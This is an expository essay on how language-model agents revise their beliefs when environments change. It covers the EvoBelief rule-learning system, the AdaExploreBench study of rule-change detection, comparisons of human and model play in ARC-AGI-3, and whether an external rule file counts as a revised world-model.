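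One example comes from ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, where the task was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent was holding the mug across the kitchen from the fridge. The frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted that the agent could cool the mug from there. A control system without learned rules tried this, nothing happened, and it was still stuck when it reached the limit of 50 decisions. Five tasks earlier, while cooling bread, EvoBelief had formed the rule that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. It had then confirmed the rule with a lettuce. With the mug, it went to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions.

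EvoBelief forms a hypothesis when an outcome contradicts the model's prediction, or when something unknown would affect the next decision. One surprise can have several explanations, so the system may keep rival hypotheses until later evidence distinguishes between them. That evidence can come from ordinary tasks or from an experiment. Before running an experiment, the system specifies which results would count for and against each hypothesis. In most of the tests, a hypothesis could guide decisions only after evidence from at least two episodes and two different objects supported it.

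When a counterexample contradicts a rule, EvoBelief first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule stops influencing decisions, but EvoBelief keeps its record so that later support can restore it. EvoBelief retires a rule permanently only when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support. This is close to the AGM postulate of minimal change, since the system gives up no more than the evidence requires.

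The language model proposes actions, predicts their outcomes and sometimes extracts facts from observations. Ordinary code, which the researchers wrote beforehand, forms the hypotheses, counts the evidence and applies the rules. The part of the model that chooses actions receives neither the rules nor any notice that a rule has overridden its choice.

### A key that stops working

The clearest test of revision used MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has to open a locked door with one of three keys and lift a box in the room behind it. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, with no signal of the switch. In the *shut-door* variant, the agent can lift the box only after putting down the key and closing the door again. In the *two-step* variant, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent then has to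 open it with empty hands. The table shows the percentage of episodes that each system solved with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Variant | Control, before switch | Control, after switch | EvoBelief, before switch | EvoBelief, after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48 | 50 | 83 | 78 |
| Shut door | 0 | 0 | 62 | 95 |
| Two-step | 2 | 0 | 78 | 82 |

In the two harder variants, EvoBelief did better after the switch, probably because it had to learn everything in the first 20 episodes and only the new key afterwards. In one shut-door run, it based every plan from episode 6 to episode 20 on a rule about the blue key. The rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief discarded the evidence from before the switch. In episode 26 an experiment confirmed a new rule about the green key, which EvoBelief used for the remaining plans. When the researchers swapped the names of all the colours and rooms,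 EvoBelief still solved 81% of episodes in the harder variants, compared with 7% for the control, so it didn't depend on what the names usually mean.

Removing either the experiments or the learned rules cut success in the harder variants from 79% to 0.4%. A version that learned rules but never carried out the plans based on them solved 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full system on the same layouts. Much of the benefit therefore came from the experiments themselves, which often brought the agent most of the way to the box.

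Wang, Yuan and colleagues made independent confirmation of rules central to their design, but they report that letting a rule guide decisions after a single supporting observation made almost no difference (68% against 70%). In MiniGrid, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a second observation adds little. Confirmation may matter more where outcomes are partly random, but these experiments don't test that.

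In ALFWorld, where the rules never changed, EvoBelief solved 66% of 134 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 43% for the control. The gap shrank from 24 to 11 percentage points when both systems could also look up earlier episodes. A plain record of past events can therefore provide some of the same benefit as the rules.

EvoBelief also found numerical laws. In a simulated laboratory, it had to tune a reactor to a frequency that depends on some property of a crystal. In one case it ruled out 16 rival laws and settled on

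$$f = 105.01\,q+90.40,$$

where $q$ is a property called the quantum gap. For a crystal it had not yet tried, the law gave 5311.6 Hz, and the reactor started at 5312. The system completed 10 of 12 easier versions of this task and 7 of 12 harder ones, while three other systems completed none. Five of its seven failures occurred where the relevant reading contained random background noise. Every law it confirmed was linear or quadratic.

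### Failing to notice a change

EvoBelief's code compares predictions with outcomes, so the language model does not have to initiate the comparison. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect a change of rules without such help.

In each episode, the model makes 96 decisions in 12 batches. In one scenario, it supervises a factory and chooses among four actions for each delayed order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another production line. It receives eight numbers about each order, but a hidden rule uses only three of them. Before each batch, the model can make up to 16 test cases, called probes, and learn how good each action would be. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. The new rule replaces one of the three relevant numbers with another and reverses the effect of one of the remaining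 two. In the factory, for instance, rising output on the production line counts against a stronger intervention before the change and in favour of one afterwards.

The researchers asked the model which numbers mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end. They kept these answers out of the model's later context so that it could not copy the first one. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes that had both.

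| Model | Identical answers | Full change identified | Old probes repeated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.1% | 19.5% | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21.9% | 17.6% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.4% | 14.5% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 44.3% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.2% | 2.4% | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.6% | 0% | 0.7 |

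A low share of identical answers is not enough to show that a model noticed the change. Llama gave different answers in two thirds of episodes but never identified the full change, so its answers probably varied because it had not learned the first rule either.

Wang, Lai and colleagues suggest that the models settle too early on a plausible but incomplete account of the environment and then do not recheck it. Consistent with this, the models' answers tended to leave out relevant numbers more often than they included irrelevant ones. But this means that the 36.3% combines two kinds of failure. A model may have kept a belief it should have dropped, or it may never have taken into account the numbers whose role changed.

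The results for the reversed number are better evidence that models hold on to old beliefs. Models recovered 33.5% of the changes to which numbers mattered, but only 10.8% of the reversals. The scoring explains part of this gap, because a reversal counted only if the model had the direction right both before and after. But in one factory episode, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes after the change that differed only in the trend of the line's output. The rising trend made a stronger action more attractive, the opposite of what the old rule implied. Despite this evidence, GPT-6 Sol still gave the old direction for the trend at the end of the episode, though it correctly reported the replaced number.

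Repeating an old probe directly tests whether a rule still holds. A model tended to identify more of the change in episodes where it repeated probes more often. GPT-6 Luna hardly ever repeated a probe, which may help explain why its answers changed so rarely. But DeepSeek repeated more probes than Gemini and identified less of the change. Forcing seven of the models to probe before every batch raised the average number of different probes from 43 to 63 but did not improve their decisions overall.

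Keeping all past cases in the context gave the models evidence they did not have to gather, and raised their average score by about 10 points on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception and lost 4 points. It also ran far fewer probes and almost never repeated one, so it may have relied on cases from before the change, as the crate module did when it trained on the old floor.

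By the standards of revision, this was an easy change. The prompt had described the four types of rule, the type stayed the same, and so did the eight numbers. Leaving aside how strongly each number counts, there are only

$$\binom{8}{3}\times2^3=448$$

ways to choose three of them and give each a direction. The models did not have to invent a variable, and what they failed at was closer to rule selection.

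### People and models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games on coloured grids without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud while they played the 25 public games, and compared these recordings with published records of language models' play. They analysed 144 games completed by 64 people and 119 runs completed by models with three *harnesses*. A harness is the program around a model that handles its memory, tools and notes.

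They counted failed attempts to reach a goal separately from wrong beliefs about how a game works. People recovered from 916 of 1,002 failed attempts (91%), and models from 728 of 822 (89%). People corrected 11 of 15 wrong beliefs, and models 451 of 593 (76%). In one game, for instance, a player believed a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. The player later found that clicking its white end was enough, and took back the earlier explanation.

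The 40-fold difference in wrong beliefs found between models and people may overstate the real difference. Models write their conclusions in notes and code, where errors are easy to find, while people leave many of theirs unsaid. People also described rules more loosely, for example saying that an enemy follows the player without saying how far behind, and loose descriptions are harder to prove wrong.

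These percentages come only from successful runs, so they do not give the general rate at which people or models correct their mistakes. Suppose 100 players each form one wrong belief that makes a game impossible to finish until it is corrected. If 60 of them correct it, only those 60 finish, and anyone who looked only at finished games would find a correction rate of 100% instead of 60%. The models must have been able to win without correcting the 142 wrong beliefs they never corrected. Liu, Warrier and colleagues left out people who gave up or ran out of time, and those people may well have had the most persistent wrong beliefs.

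The harness makes a large difference. With the Standard harness, which carries the model's notes forward, GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 public games and 137 of their 183 levels. It completed every level of all 25 games with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference lies in what the system kept from earlier steps and how it used it. A system that revises its model also has to keep the parts that were right. With the Standard harness, Astra later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised. With the Provider Adapter, it abandoned 4 of 132, but the published records for that harness contain much less of its reasoning, so this count may miss some lapses.

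### Does a changed file count as a changed model?

EvoBelief does not change the network when it replaces the blue-key rule with the green-key rule. The network still predicts, from its training, that the red key will open the door. If someone deleted the store, the old behaviour would return at once. EvoBelief has therefore not revised the network's world-model under the definition used for Othello-GPT, which locates a world-model in a network's activations.

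The system as a whole has a model of its environment that it both encodes and uses, and it revised that model when the key changed. The rule for the door is written explicitly in the store, so reading it takes no probe. Across four ALFWorld settings, rules changed 1,115 decisions, and in 907 of them the next observation fully confirmed the predicted effect. The MiniGrid version that learned rules but never carried out their plans works like an intervention on activations. It cut the rules off from behaviour, and success fell.

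A correct model outside the network helps only if the network uses it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in a simulator before acting. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did worse on average when it was available, except those in the GPT-5 family. Newer models may do better. EvoBelief avoids this problem because its code applies the rules directly, without relying on the network to use them.

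But that code is fixed too, so only the researchers can change what the system counts as evidence. An early version of EvoBelief had to find out which soil nutrients make a seed grow. It worked out the right rule and then retired it, because nothing had grown on a patch of soil that met the rule's conditions. The patch may have had no seed in it, but the system could not observe whether it did. This version completed none of its six tasks. The researchers then changed the code so that a missing plant counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough, and the new version completed 19 of 24 new tasks.

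In harnesses where the language model writes its own notes or code about a game, more depends on the frozen network. The network proposes the hypotheses and helps evaluate them, so an explanation it never generates can't enter the file. The range of a fixed learning procedure is again limited, although a file lets the network build on its earlier conclusions for much longer than a single context would. Some harnesses also check hypotheses by replaying past moves, so the evaluation doesn't depend on the network alone.

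One could object that human science works the same way. A chemist who finds that a compound breaks down at 100 °C writes this in a notebook, but her general habits of thought don't change. Nobody remembers all the published tables of melting points, yet correcting an error in them improves chemical knowledge. If changes to these records count as revisions, so should changes to a file that an AI system relies on.

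This argument fits the laboratory well but the chemist less well. If her notebook burns, she will still be careful with the compound, and she may have become suspicious of similar ones. A frozen network that loses its file retains nothing from it. On the other hand, a new student who has only the notebook is in much the same position as the network, and we would still say the laboratory has kept its knowledge.

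Scientists can also change how they judge what they have recorded. A gardener whose rule about nutrients failed on an empty patch of soil might check for a seed before giving up the rule. A system could do the same if it could rewrite its standards of evidence, but in EvoBelief those standards are part of the fixed code.
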